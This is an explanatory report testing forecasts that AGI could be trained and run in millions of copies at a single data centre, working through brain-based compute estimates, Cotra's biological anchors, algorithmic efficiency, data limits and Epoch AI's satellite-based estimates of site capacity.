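# Compute, cost and timeline assumptions behind AGI in a single data centre

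## The claim and the quantities needed to check it

In this report, artificial general intelligence (AGI) means an AI system that can do virtually any cognitive work a human professional can. Some forecasters predict that a company will produce such a system in a single very large data centre, a campus of buildings full of AI chips, and then use the same chips to run millions of copies of it. Their predicted dates range from the late 2020s to the early 2030s.

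Training is the computation that produces a model, the large file of numbers at the core of an AI system. Inference is the computation that runs the finished model to produce output. Both can use the same chips, so a developer that finishes a training run already owns hardware that can run the model. An outsider can estimate most of what the forecast depends on: the computation that training takes, the computing capacity of one campus, the power, chips and money the campus needs, and the work the finished system could do.

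### Where the claim comes from

The best-known version comes from Dario Amodei's October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, finds "AGI" imprecise and writes of "powerful AI" instead. By this he means a model that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields, can use every interface available to a person working at a computer, and can carry out tasks lasting days or weeks on its own. It has no body, but it can control laboratory equipment and robots. The resources used to train it can run millions of instances, which work at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed, either separately or together. He calls this a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", and thought it could come as early as 2026, or much later.

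This is a higher bar than AGI as defined above. A forecaster who estimates the cost of training a system that matches a competent professional, then describes the effects of a million systems that match Nobel laureates, is using two different standards of capability.

The essay contains little arithmetic. Amodei's only reason for the millions of instances, given in a parenthesis, is that the number matches projected cluster sizes for about 2027 (a cluster is a set of chips linked to work together). He supports only the speed claim in a footnote, which says that AI systems of 2024 could read a page in a couple of seconds and write one in about 20, and that larger models had so far slowed things down roughly as much as faster chips had sped them up.

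Amodei restated the claim twice in 2026. In January, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, he repeated the definition and said powerful AI could be one to two years away, or considerably further. He asked readers to imagine 50 million people, all more capable than any Nobel laureate, appearing somewhere in the world around 2027 and taking ten cognitive actions for every one that other countries take. In June, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he raised the imagined population to 100 million, with 10 million assigned to military strategy, another 10 million to drone manufacture, and so on. He wrote that if anything close to this arrives, AI is likely to be the dominant source of any nation's military and economic power.

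Both later figures are suppositions, so the growth from "millions" to 100 million does not show that the forecast was revised. They may also count human equivalents rather than instances. A million instances at 10 to 100 times human speed would do as much work as 10 to 100 million equally able people, so "millions of instances" and "50 million geniuses" could describe the same hardware. If the 50 million are human equivalents, multiplying them by the speed advantage counts the speed twice.

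Aschenbrenner (2024), a former OpenAI employee, published a version of the claim with more numbers four months before Amodei's first essay. In *Situational Awareness*, a book-length manuscript, he called AGI by 2027 "strikingly plausible". He extrapolates from trends in which compute and algorithmic efficiency each grow by about half an order of magnitude a year, or about threefold, which makes a combined factor of ten a year. To this he adds "unhobbling", his term for the gains from turning a chatbot into an agent that can act. He argues that hundreds of millions of AGIs could then compress a decade of algorithmic progress into one year.

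In the chapter *IIIa. Racing to the Trillion-Dollar Cluster*, he forecasts that many trillions of dollars will go into chips, data centres and power for ever larger clusters before the end of the decade, and that US electricity production will grow by tens of percent. He also holds, as Lawfare reported when the manuscript came out, that the first country to reach superintelligence will have a decisive economic and military advantage.

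However, Aschenbrenner does not put all the copies in one place. In *II. From AGI to Superintelligence*, he expects many millions of them, perhaps 100 million human equivalents, to run on "inference GPU fleets". GPUs are the most common type of AI chip, and a fleet can be spread across dozens of data centres.

### Three claims in one phrase

"In a datacenter" can therefore mean three things:

- **Training:** a developer trains AGI at one site.
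- **Running:** one site runs AGI in millions of copies.
- **National weight:** the output of one site is enough to matter on the scale of a nation.

Writers often merge claims about a single AI cluster with claims about Amodei's imagined country of geniuses. *Country of geniuses in a data center* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), a Fortune article on Amodei's January essay, ran under a headline that gives "every AI cluster" the brainpower of 50 million Nobel Prize winners. In the essay, 50 million is the population of one imagined country, which Amodei uses to ask what a national security adviser should worry about.

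A developer could train a model on a single campus and then serve it from many, as Aschenbrenner's fleets suggest. The model might also need so much computing for each task that the campus where it was trained could run only a few thousand copies.

A model can run at one site even if it was trained at another, or at several at once. In *AI 2027*, a scenario of near-term AI development, the leading company's cluster is a network of campuses across the United States, with the computing capacity of 2.5 million H100 chips and 2 gigawatts of power. Fibre cables worth billions of dollars connect the campuses so that they work almost as if they were next door to each other. A model trained on such a network would still be easy to move. For example, a model with a trillion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) takes up about one terabyte at 8 bits per parameter, which fits on an ordinary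 disk drive. Its owner could load it at one campus and run every copy there.

A site's importance to a nation is harder to specify, because it does not depend only on the number of copies. One site might matter with far fewer than a million copies, or with a system short of AGI. Amodei wrote in June 2026 that Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model with strong cybersecurity abilities, had already proved that AI models were tools of national strategic consequence, though he still expected powerful AI to be a year or two away. He has a commercial interest in that judgement, but it separates strategic importance from AGI.

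The opposite case, in which millions of copies run at one site but have only a modest effect, is just as coherent. Amodei's 2024 essay gives several reasons. Experiments on cells and animals can only run so fast. Some fields lack data that reasoning can't replace, and chaotic systems stay unpredictable. Laws, habits and clinical trials slow the use of whatever the AI finds. Amodei expects intelligence to find ways around many of these limits over time, so whether the AI has the weight of a nation depends partly on how many years it is given.

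The three claims require different evidence. Checking the training claim requires a total amount of computation and a deadline. Checking the running claim requires the speed and memory per copy. Checking the claim of national weight requires knowing what the copies produce and how much of it the rest of the economy or the state can use. An argument can refute one of these claims without refuting the others.

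### The units

**FLOP and FLOP/s.** FLOP is a total count of arithmetic operations, and FLOP/s is the number of operations hardware does per second. The notation 2e29 means a 2 followed by 29 zeros. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, has a peak speed of about 1.98e15 FLOP/s, so at that speed it would do 1.7e20 FLOP in a day. Many writers use "FLOPs" and "FLOPS" for either quantity, so it is worth checking whether a figure is a total or a rate.

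**Numerical precision.** A chip works faster on numbers with fewer bits, but its arithmetic is less precise. The H100's peak at 16-bit precision is about half its 8-bit peak. Epoch AI's *Methodology*, which documents the research institute's public database of AI data centres, uses the 8-bit figure because, to the institute's knowledge, most frontier training runs use 8-bit numbers. It considers a 4-bit format more likely for inference. The manufacturer's data sheet lists 3.958e15 FLOP/s for the H100, but this assumes sparsity, a technique that skips part of the arithmetic and that frontier training mostly does not use. Epoch AI therefore halves the figure. Using it unhalved would cut the estimated number of chips needed by half.

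**H100-equivalent.** This unit expresses the capacity of mixed hardware as the number of H100s with the same peak 8-bit performance. One million H100-equivalents is 1.98e21 FLOP/s. A site with more H100-equivalents doesn't necessarily use more power. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, has 1,019,000 H100-equivalents on 824 megawatts, while the site Amazon built for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, which uses different chips, has 818,000 on 1,037 megawatts. The unit also doesn't measure memory, which often limits how quickly a model can run.

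**Utilisation** is the share of a site's peak computing speed that a workload achieves. It is below 100% in any real workload because chips wait for data, for each other and for repairs. Epoch AI lists Colossus 2 in Memphis as the largest site by computing, with 1,475,000 H100-equivalents. Its peak is 2.9e21 FLOP/s, so a 100-day run on the whole site at 30% utilisation would come to about 7.6e27 FLOP. A utilisation figure needs to be given with its numerical precision, because 30% of the 16-bit peak is only 15% of the 8-bit peak.

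**IT power and facility power.** IT power is the electrical capacity for the computing hardware alone. Facility power adds cooling, lighting and losses. The ratio of facility power to IT power is called power usage effectiveness, or PUE. The 99 sites in Epoch AI's database have 20.4 gigawatts of facility power and 15.7 gigawatts of IT power, a ratio of 1.3. When a company announces a "one-gigawatt data centre", it may mean either. At a PUE of 1.4, one gigawatt of facility power leaves 714 megawatts for computing. Companies usually publish an average PUE for the year, such as Google's 1.09 for 2025, but a site needs enough capacity for its hottest days. For that peak, Epoch AI assumes a PUE of 1.2 at the largest cloud companies and 1.4 elsewhere.

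**Site.** Epoch AI counts a group of buildings as one data centre if they are close together (as a rule of thumb, less than 10 km apart), share a hardware owner or an operator, and hold hardware specialised for AI. The buildings need not be networked together, so a "site" in this sense may contain several clusters that could not take part in the same training run without further cabling. When measuring land area, Epoch AI includes the substations beside a campus but excludes a power plant further away.

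Other counts differ, and official ones help little because, as the newsletter Slow Boring points out, "data center" is not really a regulatory category for the US federal government. In Loudoun County, Virginia, two small NTT data centres with a Greek restaurant and a concrete-coating business between them count as two. New Carlisle counts as one, although some of its buildings are further apart than the two NTT data centres.

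### The order of the estimate

Each step takes a number from the steps before it, so an early error travels through everything that follows.

1. Choose the computation that training AGI takes, in FLOP.
2. Choose a duration and a utilisation, derive the capacity in H100-equivalents, and ask when one site could hold it.
3. Convert the capacity into IT power and facility power.
4. Check the supply of chips and memory.
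5. Add up the cost and ask who could pay.
6. Divide the site's capacity by what one human-equivalent worker needs. (A human-equivalent worker is the amount of AI output that replaces one person's work.)
7. Ask whether the work has to happen at one site at all.
8. Turn growth in computing into a date.

A training run of 2e29 FLOP at one site, lasting 100 days at 30% utilisation and 8-bit precision, can serve as the worked example for all eight steps. A hundred days are 8.64 million seconds, so the site must sustain 2.3e22 FLOP/s. At 30% utilisation, its peak must be 7.7e22 FLOP/s. Dividing that by an H100's 8-bit peak of 1.98e15 FLOP/s gives 39 million H100-equivalents, about 26 times the estimate for Colossus 2.

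| Input | Value in the example | A different choice | H100s needed at one site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training computation | 2e29 FLOP | 2e28 FLOP | 3.9 million |
| Duration | 100 days | 200 days | 19.5 million |
| Utilisation | 30% | 40% | 29 million |
| Precision | 8-bit | 16-bit | 78 million |

The 2e29 FLOP figure is a test value taken from projections of the largest training run that developers could manage by 2030 if power, chips and data allow. These projections estimate what is feasible and are not evidence that AGI needs this much computation or that this much would be enough. Every quantity in the chain up to the cost scales roughly in proportion to this figure, so a reader who prefers 2e28 can divide the chips, power and cost by ten. It is also by far the least certain of the four inputs. Reasonable choices of duration, utilisation or precision change the result by about a factor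 of two, while estimates of the training computation for AGI differ by many orders of magnitude.

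## How much computing it might take to train AGI

Nobody has trained AGI, so forecasters can only estimate how much computation it takes. Some reason from the human brain, the one system known to have general intelligence. Others start from existing AI models and estimate how much larger the next ones must be. Either estimate can be compared with the worked example's 2e29 FLOP, which reflects only how much computation developers could supply.

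### What the brain computes

*New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes to Match the Human Brain* (Carlsmith, 2020) estimates how many FLOP per second would be enough to do any cognitive task the brain can do. Carlsmith's main method counts the signals between brain cells. The brain has roughly 1e11 neurons, connected by 1e14 to 1e15 synapses, and he thinks each neuron most plausibly fires 0.1 to 1 times a second. That makes 1e13 to 1e15 signals across synapses every second. He allows 1 to 100 FLOP to model the effect of each signal, which gives 1e13 to 1e17 FLOP/s. He expects this range to cover learning too, and other kinds of signalling to add little because they are slower, rarer or less precise.

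Carlsmith also estimated the brain's computation by scaling up from the retina, which researchers understand better than most brain tissue. Hans Moravec's estimate, which treats the retina as a detector of edges and motion, implies 1e12 to 1e15 calculations per second for the whole brain. Neural networks that predict the retina's output imply 1e16 to 1e20 FLOP/s, which Carlsmith takes as weak evidence that his main range is too low. Overall, he thinks it more likely than not that 1e15 FLOP/s is enough to perform the brain's tasks, and puts the chance that they require more than 1e21 FLOP/s at under 10%.

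An H100's peak speed exceeds 1e15 FLOP/s, so by Carlsmith's central estimate one chip could match the computation of a human mind. But his estimate covers only running a system that already has the right software. Creating that software through training takes much more computation.

*Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (Byrnes, 2023) argues for a lower figure. Byrnes assumes 1e13 to 1e14 signals a second in the brain and 1 FLOP for each. He regards 1e14 FLOP/s as a very conservative upper bound, because a programmer who understood the brain's learning algorithm could write it directly for a chip without simulating neurons. Similarly, multiplying two numbers on a laptop takes far less computing than simulating every transistor of a pocket calculator that multiplies them. Nvidia's RTX 4090, a graphics card for gaming PCs, does about 8.3e13 FLOP/s. Byrnes gives a 75% probability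 that one gaming PC with this card could run, at human speed, an AGI with the scientific ability of John von Neumann, once researchers have had a few years to refine the algorithm.

Several readers disputed the comparison between brains and chips. A graphics card reaches its rated speed only on dense blocks of numbers, whereas the brain's connections are sparse, so imitating them with dense arithmetic might take 1e17 FLOP/s. Memory could be a tighter limit. If each of 68 billion neurons has a thousand connections and each connection takes one byte, the model fills 68 terabytes. Storing it would take nearly a thousand H100s, although a few dozen could do the arithmetic.

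Byrnes replies that a program doesn't need a counterpart for every neuron and synapse. He first guessed that an adult brain stores no more than about 10 gigabytes of learned information, which the card could read through a hundred times a second. In 2024 he raised this to 100 gigabytes, after a reader reminded him of people who have memorised thousands of books, but he kept his headline probabilities. The new figure exceeds the card's 24 gigabytes of memory, though a PC also has slower memory.

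The computation needed for training depends far more on how efficiently the system learns. Byrnes points out that raising a newborn to be a competent 20-year-old engineer takes about 20 times the computation of one year of the engineer's work. The writer Holden Karnofsky put the same ratio for AI at several hundred million, apparently by extrapolating from language models. At 1e14 FLOP/s, a year of work takes about 3e21 FLOP. The human ratio gives a training requirement of 6e22 FLOP, and a ratio of 300 million gives about 1e30 FLOP.

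The lower figure is thousands of times smaller than training runs that developers have already completed. If it were right, AGI would not need a giant site, but it would need a learning algorithm about as efficient as the brain's, which nobody has demonstrated. Byrnes expects that important new ideas are needed. His argument is better evidence that AGI could eventually be trained with little computing than that the first AGI will be.

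### Cotra's biological anchors

Cotra's *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020) draws on Carlsmith's analysis to estimate the computation needed to train transformative AI (TAI), a system that could, for example, raise the world's economic growth from about 3% to about 30% a year. The brain is a proof of concept, because whatever computation "trained" it was enough to produce general intelligence. As Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors* explains, there is no single obvious way to count that computation, so Cotra uses six hypotheses, which she calls anchors.

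Two of the anchors come from simple multiplication. For the lifetime anchor, she multiplies 1e15 FLOP/s by the billion seconds in the first 32 years of life, which gives 1e24 FLOP. She then raises the median a thousandfold, partly because AI models already need far more data than people do. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, learned from about 100 human lifetimes' worth of text. For the evolution anchor, she multiplies the 1e16 seconds or so since the first neurons appeared by 1e25 FLOP/s, her guess for all the nervous systems alive at any one time, which gives 1e41 FLOP.

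The other four use a formula:

Training FLOP = F × H × K·P^α

F is the computation the model does per second of experience at human speed. Cotra's median is 1e16 FLOP, ten times her central estimate for the brain. P is the number of parameters, with a median of 3e14 if the model resembles current neural networks. K and α describe how the number of data points grows with the number of parameters. H is the "effective horizon", the number of seconds of experience that one data point takes. It may be a second or less for predicting the next word, but could be months for a skill whose results take that long to show.

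| Anchor | What sets the requirement | Median, in FLOP, with 2020 algorithms |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | One human's brain activity to age 32, times 1,000 | 1e27 |
| Short horizon | Neural network, about 32 seconds per data point | 1e31 |
| Genome | As many parameters as the human genome has bytes, horizons of 1 to 32 years | 3e33 |
| Medium horizon | Neural network, about 9 hours per data point | 3e34 |
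| Long horizon | Neural network, about a year per data point | 1e38 |
| Evolution | All animal nervous systems since the first neurons | 1e41 |

The medians span 14 orders of magnitude. Horizon length alone accounts for a difference of seven orders of magnitude between the short and long versions of the neural-network anchor, and Cotra calls it her biggest source of uncertainty. The effective horizon stays short if skills learned over seconds carry over to tasks lasting months. But if a system has to practise months-long tasks from start to finish, even a small share of such practice accounts for most of the computing needed for training.

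She illustrates this with a simple model in which a fixed fraction of the data goes to the shortest tasks, the same fraction of the remainder to the next shortest, and so on. The effective horizon is 15 minutes if the fraction is 0.8, and 4.4 years, about 150,000 times as long, if it is 0.2. No experiment has yet settled which fraction is closer to the truth for AGI.

According to CeSIA, a French AI safety organisation, Cotra's forecast gives the short, medium and long horizon anchors weights of 15%, 30% and 20%. The remaining 35% goes to the other three anchors and to the possibility that all six are too low.

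Cotra also excludes the amounts of computation that developers could already afford in 2020. If so little were enough, she argues, some company would already have built the system, or at least one with a massive economic effect. This raises the lifetime median from 1e27 to 1e28 FLOP. The same argument now excludes larger amounts. Training Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, took about 5e26 FLOP by published estimates, or 500 times the unadjusted lifetime figure, and did not produce AGI.

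All these medians are for training with 2020 algorithms. To compare them with a training run in 2030, a forecaster has to estimate how much less computation the same result will take by then.

### Algorithmic efficiency

Gains in algorithmic efficiency reduce the computing needed to reach a fixed level of performance. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimated from historical language models that this requirement halved about every eight months, a gain of 2.8 times a year, or about 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023.

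Published estimates of the annual gain in recent years range from about 3-fold to about 60-fold. Over three years, the lower rate compounds to 27-fold and the higher one to 216,000-fold, so the choice of rate can outweigh every other assumption in a forecast.

The estimates differ partly because they measure different things. Byrnes's *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* compares three that nearly agree, including Amodei's guess of a 4-fold improvement a year and a 3-fold improvement a year measured from falling prices. Amodei's guess is about training, but the price figure reflects the falling cost of running a model, which Byrnes attributes mostly to distillation, where a developer trains a small model to imitate a larger one. Estimates of how cheaply developers can match last year's best model may also include gains from distillation. They are a poor guide to the cost of the first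 AGI, because it will have no larger AGI to imitate.

Most estimates also count better data as better algorithms. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, compared model recipes from GPT-2 to OLMo-2 with datasets from the same years, 2019 to 2025. In their small-scale experiments, most of the progress came from the data. They caution that this doesn't mean the work on models mattered little. *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) points to signs that algorithms themselves have contributed more since reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward) began to work for language models.

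Whether algorithmic progress came from data or code matters for extrapolation, because a developer can replace a poor dataset with a well-filtered one only once. The distinction may not matter to a forecaster who wants only the total. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* adds that relaxing some of the modelling assumptions could change certain estimates nearly tenfold.

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to reproduce the 22,000-fold gain by experiment. They trained small Transformers, the type of network behind most current language models, varying one component at a time, such as the optimiser or the way the network encodes word order, and measured how much computing each version needed to reach the same performance. Most changes reduced the computing needed by less than a factor of two. Combined with the switch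 to the Transformer from the LSTM, an older type of network, the changes reduced it 7.9-fold, whereas multiplying the separate gains would have predicted 21.7-fold. Even after adding published estimates for improvements they had not tested, they could explain less than a 100-fold gain at small scale.

Comparing networks of different sizes revealed most of the missing gain. The Transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew from 7.9-fold to 29-fold as the required performance rose. Extrapolating to the computing used for notable models in 2023, about 1.3e22 FLOP, gives a 352-fold gain from switching from the LSTM to an early Transformer. A better balance between model size and data multiplied that by another 3.7. Smaller improvements brought the total to 3,360-fold, or a factor of 2.1 a year. The switch to the Transformer and the better balance made up 88% of the total on a logarithmic scale.

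The result also undermines the use of a single annual rate for efficiency gains, because the rate depends on the baseline. A series of ever larger modern models appears to gain 63% in efficiency each year when compared with the LSTM, but gains nothing beyond a one-time factor of two when compared with an ordinary Transformer. The apparent yearly progress comes from using the Transformer, an old invention, at ever larger scale.

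The evidence for this is still thin. The largest network in the experiments had 29 million parameters, so the results for 2023 rest on a long extrapolation, and Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that better tuning of the LSTMs might narrow the gap. They did not test datasets or anything from after 2023. Ho and colleagues also looked for improvements that grow with scale and found the effect negligible in the historical record. But historical models grew larger as algorithms improved, so the two effects are hard to separate. The controlled experiments by Gundlach and colleagues avoid that problem, so their finding deserves weight even though the experiments were small.

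The usual model is C = A × T, where C is capability, A is the quality of the algorithms and T is the training computation. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) offers an extreme alternative, C = min(A, T) × T, in which better algorithms help only a developer with enough computing to use them. With A at 100 and T at 10, doubling A changes nothing, while doubling T quadruples C. If this alternative is right, forecasters cannot treat efficiency as a multiplier that grows each year regardless of how much computing developers have.

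Under this formula, a very large site would gain more from new ideas than a small one, and a shortage of chips would slow both kinds of progress. The paper also gives a less restrictive explanation, which is that researchers may have found algorithms that favour large scale because they were scaling up. If computing stopped growing, they might look for other kinds of algorithm.

### Extrapolating from current models

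Effective compute is the physical computation used in a training run multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency since a base year. If physical computation grows by a factor of 4.5 a year and efficiency by a factor of 3, effective compute grows by a factor of 13.5 a year. Aschenbrenner's figure of tenfold growth a year comes from this kind of calculation.

The method needs an end point as well as a growth rate, and forecasters often base the end point on past increases in compute. GPT-4, for example, took about 10,000 times as much computation to train as GPT-2. Suppose AGI would need 5e30 FLOP with mid-2025 algorithms, 10,000 times the effective compute of Grok 4. If algorithmic efficiency doubles every year until the start of 2030, the training run would take 2.2e29 physical FLOP, close to the worked example. It would take 3.6e28 FLOP if efficiency triples every year, and 1.6e26 FLOP,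 less than Grok 4 took, if efficiency grows tenfold every year.

The factor of 10,000 is only an analogy. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, which Google DeepMind commissioned, relies heavily on scaling trends but concludes that they cannot predict when general intelligence will arrive. Benchmarks may leave out the human tasks that are hardest for AI. Even if scale drives progress, the report finds it unclear how much more scale AGI needs, or whether it also needs new algorithms. Estimates of effective compute can show that future systems will use far more of it than current ones, but not how much AGI requires.

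### How large a training run could be

Epoch AI finds that the compute used in the largest training runs has grown by a factor of 4 to 5 each year since 2010. If growth continues at that pace from Grok 4's 5e26 FLOP, the largest run will reach 2e29 FLOP during 2029. Developers have released stronger models since Grok 4 but rarely disclose how much compute they used, so the current record may already be higher.

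The 2e29 figure comes from an earlier study, *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* (2024). Epoch AI first projected training computation to 2030, assuming growth of about 4 times a year. This gave 5,000 times the computation used to train Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model that took 4e25 FLOP. Epoch AI then examined whether power, chip production, data and the delays inside the computation would allow a run of that size. For each constraint, it conservatively estimated the supply in 2030. It assumed that one developer could secure 10% to 40% of the available power and chips, and that a run could last two to nine months.

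The study concluded that training runs of around 2e29 FLOP are likely to be possible, and that power would be the first constraint to limit them. It allows a run to be spread across several sites. A single campus would reach 2e29 FLOP only near the top of its power range and in a run of more than 300 days, compared with 100 days in the worked example.

The computing used in frontier training runs cannot keep growing 4 to 5 times a year indefinitely, because the stock of chips is growing more slowly. In *AI in 2030*, Epoch AI estimates that installed computing capacity grows 2.3 times a year and that one frontier training run uses about 2.5% of it. If capacity keeps growing at that rate and runs grow 4.5 times a year, a single run would occupy every leading AI chip in the world after about five and a half years. The trend therefore has to slow by the early 2030s, unless chip production speeds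 up.

More recent figures show a similar gap. Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, a list of its findings, estimates that the amount of new AI computing sold has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, while spending on computing grows 3 times a year at OpenAI and 4 times at Anthropic. The largest developers can grow faster than the market for some years by taking a larger share of it.

Training text could run short before computing power does. A common rule is to use about 20 tokens of training data per parameter, and *Synthetic data powering pretraining* (2026) uses this rule as its reference line. A token is the unit of text a language model reads and writes, about three quarters of an English word. Training takes about 6 FLOP per parameter per token. Under these two rules, the computation in FLOP equals 0.3 times the square of the number of tokens, so a 2e29 FLOP run would take about 820 trillion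 tokens and 41 trillion parameters.

Epoch AI estimated that the indexed web held about 500 trillion words of unique text and would grow 50% by 2030, to about 750 trillion words, or roughly 1,000 trillion tokens. The training run would need four fifths of that text, even if none of it were discarded for poor quality.

Developers can use the same text more than once, and images, video and audio could perhaps triple the supply. After allowing for quality and repetition, Epoch AI estimated that there would be 400 trillion to 20,000 trillion usable tokens, enough for training runs of 6e28 to 2e32 FLOP. The bottom of that range is below 2e29 FLOP, so on pessimistic assumptions there would be too little data for the example run.

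Mixture-of-experts models, a common design, make the data shortage worse. They use only some of their parameters for each token, which saves computation, but *Synthetic data powering pretraining* reports that the amount of data they need grows with their total number of parameters. Repeating the data more than about twice also harms them more than other models.

Developers can also have models generate their own training material. Epoch AI expects that this synthetic data, together with images and video, can overcome the shortage, because reasoning models can learn from their own attempts at problems. However, AGI may need records of people carrying out long tasks in every kind of job, which could take years or decades to collect. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) examines this problem and concludes that data limits would slow an AI-driven acceleration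 but not stop it.

**Reinforcement learning.** Pre-training, in which a model learns to predict a large body of text, used to account for nearly all the computation in a training run, but this may no longer be true. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* describes reports in late 2024 that larger pre-training runs no longer produced worthwhile gains, and the disappointment over GPT-4.5 in early 2025. Capabilities still kept improving. According to SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science*, OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same pre-trained model, GPT-4o, and for 18 months its gains came from later training, mainly reinforcement learning.

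A forecaster who tracked only pre-training would have concluded that scaling had stopped. But adding pre-training and reinforcement learning compute together assumes that they are interchangeable, although they draw on different data and may improve different skills. In the worked example, 2e29 FLOP covers both. If half of it goes to reinforcement learning, pre-training needs about 580 trillion tokens instead of 820 trillion.

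### The answer under three anchors

The next table converts three of Cotra's anchors into requirements for 2030. Each cell gives the physical training computation, followed by the number of H100-equivalents one site would need for a 100-day run at 30% utilisation and 8-bit precision. The 100-fold gain is roughly the most that Gundlach and colleagues could explain at small scale over about a decade. The last column assumes a gain of 3 times a year from 2020, or 59,000-fold by 2030.

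| Anchor, with 2020 algorithms | No gain in efficiency | 100-fold gain by 2030 | 3 times a year to 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime, 1e28 FLOP | 1e28 FLOP; 2 million | 1e26 FLOP; 20,000 | 1.7e23 FLOP; 33 |
| Short horizon, 1e31 FLOP | 1e31 FLOP; 2 billion | 1e29 FLOP; 20 million | 1.7e26 FLOP; 33,000 |
| Medium horizon, 3e34 FLOP | 3e34 FLOP; 6 trillion | 3e32 FLOP; 59 billion | 5e29 FLOP; 99 million |

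No site could supply the compute that the evolution anchor requires. Even with a 59,000-fold gain, it would take more than 8 million runs of 2e29 FLOP each.

The cell that combines the lifetime anchor with a threefold yearly efficiency gain implies that training AGI would have taken only 4e25 FLOP by 2025. Grok 4 used about 12 times that much and did not become AGI, so either the anchor is too low or the efficiency gain is too high for this purpose.

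Two cells come close to the worked example: the short horizon with a 100-fold gain, and the medium horizon with a threefold gain each year. They rest on incompatible views of how AI learns and how fast algorithms improve, so their agreement is not evidence for 2e29. It does show how easily a forecaster can start with a date and a site, then choose an anchor to fit them. To guard against this, a forecaster can fix the anchor and the efficiency rate before calculating any date, and report the neighbouring cells.

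Mixing up the units is just as easy. Cotra's medians are in 2020 FLOP, so later efficiency gains reduce them, while Epoch AI's 2e29 is in physical FLOP. Comparing the short-horizon anchor with 2e29 without adjusting for efficiency makes AGI appear to need 50 times as much compute as the run provides. Counting efficiency twice, by lowering the requirement to 2030 levels and multiplying the 2e29 by the gain since 2020, understates the compute AGI needs relative to the run by a factor of up to 59,000.

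Forecasters can double count in a subtler way with reasoning models. In an estimate that Gundlach and colleagues cite, moving from conventional to reasoning models is worth a tenfold increase in pre-training computation. A forecaster who includes that factor in algorithmic efficiency and also adds the reinforcement-learning computation that produced it counts the same improvement twice, once as a reduction in the computation required and once as an increase.

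## How much computing one site can hold, and when

The worked example needs 39 million H100-equivalents at one site. In late November 2026 the largest site, Colossus 2, had about 1.5 million. It belongs to SpaceX, which bought Elon Musk's AI company xAI in February 2026. SpaceX has disclosed some of its chip counts, but most owners disclose little, so forecasters have to rely on outside estimates of what each site holds. They also have to assume how fast the largest site will grow.

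### Estimating capacity from outside

AI chips turn their electricity into heat, and at most of the largest sites the cooling equipment is too big to fit indoors. Epoch AI counts the cooling units in satellite and aerial photographs. It estimates how much heat each unit can remove from its type, its floor area and its fans, using a model fitted to the specifications of hundreds of products. Then:

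IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

The overhead allows for heat from power supplies and lighting. One building at Google's Omaha site has seven cooling towers with two 5.5-metre fans each. The model gives them a total cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts, which almost exactly matches the capacity implied by the water flow stated in a permit.

Air-quality permits for backup diesel generators can also help estimate how much power a site uses. The permits list the number and size of the generators, and owners often install enough to carry the whole site. These estimates are becoming less reliable, because some of the largest AI sites have backup for much less power than they use.

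Epoch AI uses the owner's chip count for a site if there is one. Otherwise, it infers the type of chip from what the company was buying at the time, then divides the site's IT power by the power each chip needs, including its share of the power used by servers and the network.

Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) combines several kinds of evidence to estimate one site's capacity. Photographs from September 2025 show 121 chillers, enough to cool about 200 megawatts. SpaceX's filing for its stock-market listing describes a first cluster of about 110,000 Nvidia GB200 processors using 210 megawatts. Epoch AI takes this to be the power of the servers alone and adds 14% for other computing hardware, which gives 239 megawatts of IT power. Each processor counts as about 2.5 H100s, so the cluster had 278,000 H100-equivalents. The same method gives 556,000 H100-equivalents in April 2026 and 1,112,000 in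 June, when they used 946 megawatts. The visible cooling equipment suggested about 850 megawatts for June, and the gas turbines suggested about 900.

The model's estimates can be far off if someone misidentifies the equipment. Epoch AI mistook the air-cooled condensers at Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin for cooling towers and estimated 1.5 gigawatts, far too much for a building of that size. The model doesn't cover Amazon's standard buildings because they have no visible fans.

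In theory, a site's true cooling capacity could be twice or half Epoch AI's estimate. When Epoch AI compared the model's results with other available figures, the results were between 77% and 118% of those figures, but they were this close partly because Epoch AI had tuned the model on the same figures. Epoch AI expects 80% of its IT power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the truth. For computing capacity at record-holding sites, it expects 80% to be within a factor of 1.3, and the dates to be right within three months.

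Some revisions have been larger. In June 2026, Epoch AI projected that Google's site in Cedar Rapids, Iowa, would hold 310,000 H100-equivalents by May 2027. Six weeks later, Epoch AI's *Google Cedar Rapids* (2026) raised the projection to 816,000 for the same quarter. Estimates for future sites depend on which chips the owner will install, and photographs can't show that.

### The record so far

Epoch AI used these estimates to track which site has been the world's largest since August 2024, when the investment boom that followed ChatGPT began to produce finished data centres. The table shows most of the records, with newer estimates for Colossus 2 and the record holders that Epoch AI projected in June 2026.

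| Date | Largest site | H100-equivalents | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | Colossus 1, Memphis (xAI) | 100,000 | Operating |
| February 2025 | Colossus 1 | 200,000 | Operating |
| June 2025 | New Carlisle, Indiana (Amazon) | 300,000 | Operating |
| October 2025 | Fairwater Atlanta (Microsoft) | 370,000 | Operating |
| March 2026 | New Carlisle | 690,000 | Operating |
| May 2026 | Prometheus, Ohio (Meta) | 760,000 | Operating |
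| June 2026 | Colossus 2, Memphis (SpaceX) | 1.1 million | Operating |
| November 2026 | Colossus 2 | 1.5 million | Operating |
| October 2027 | Goodnight (Google) | 2.0 million | Projected |
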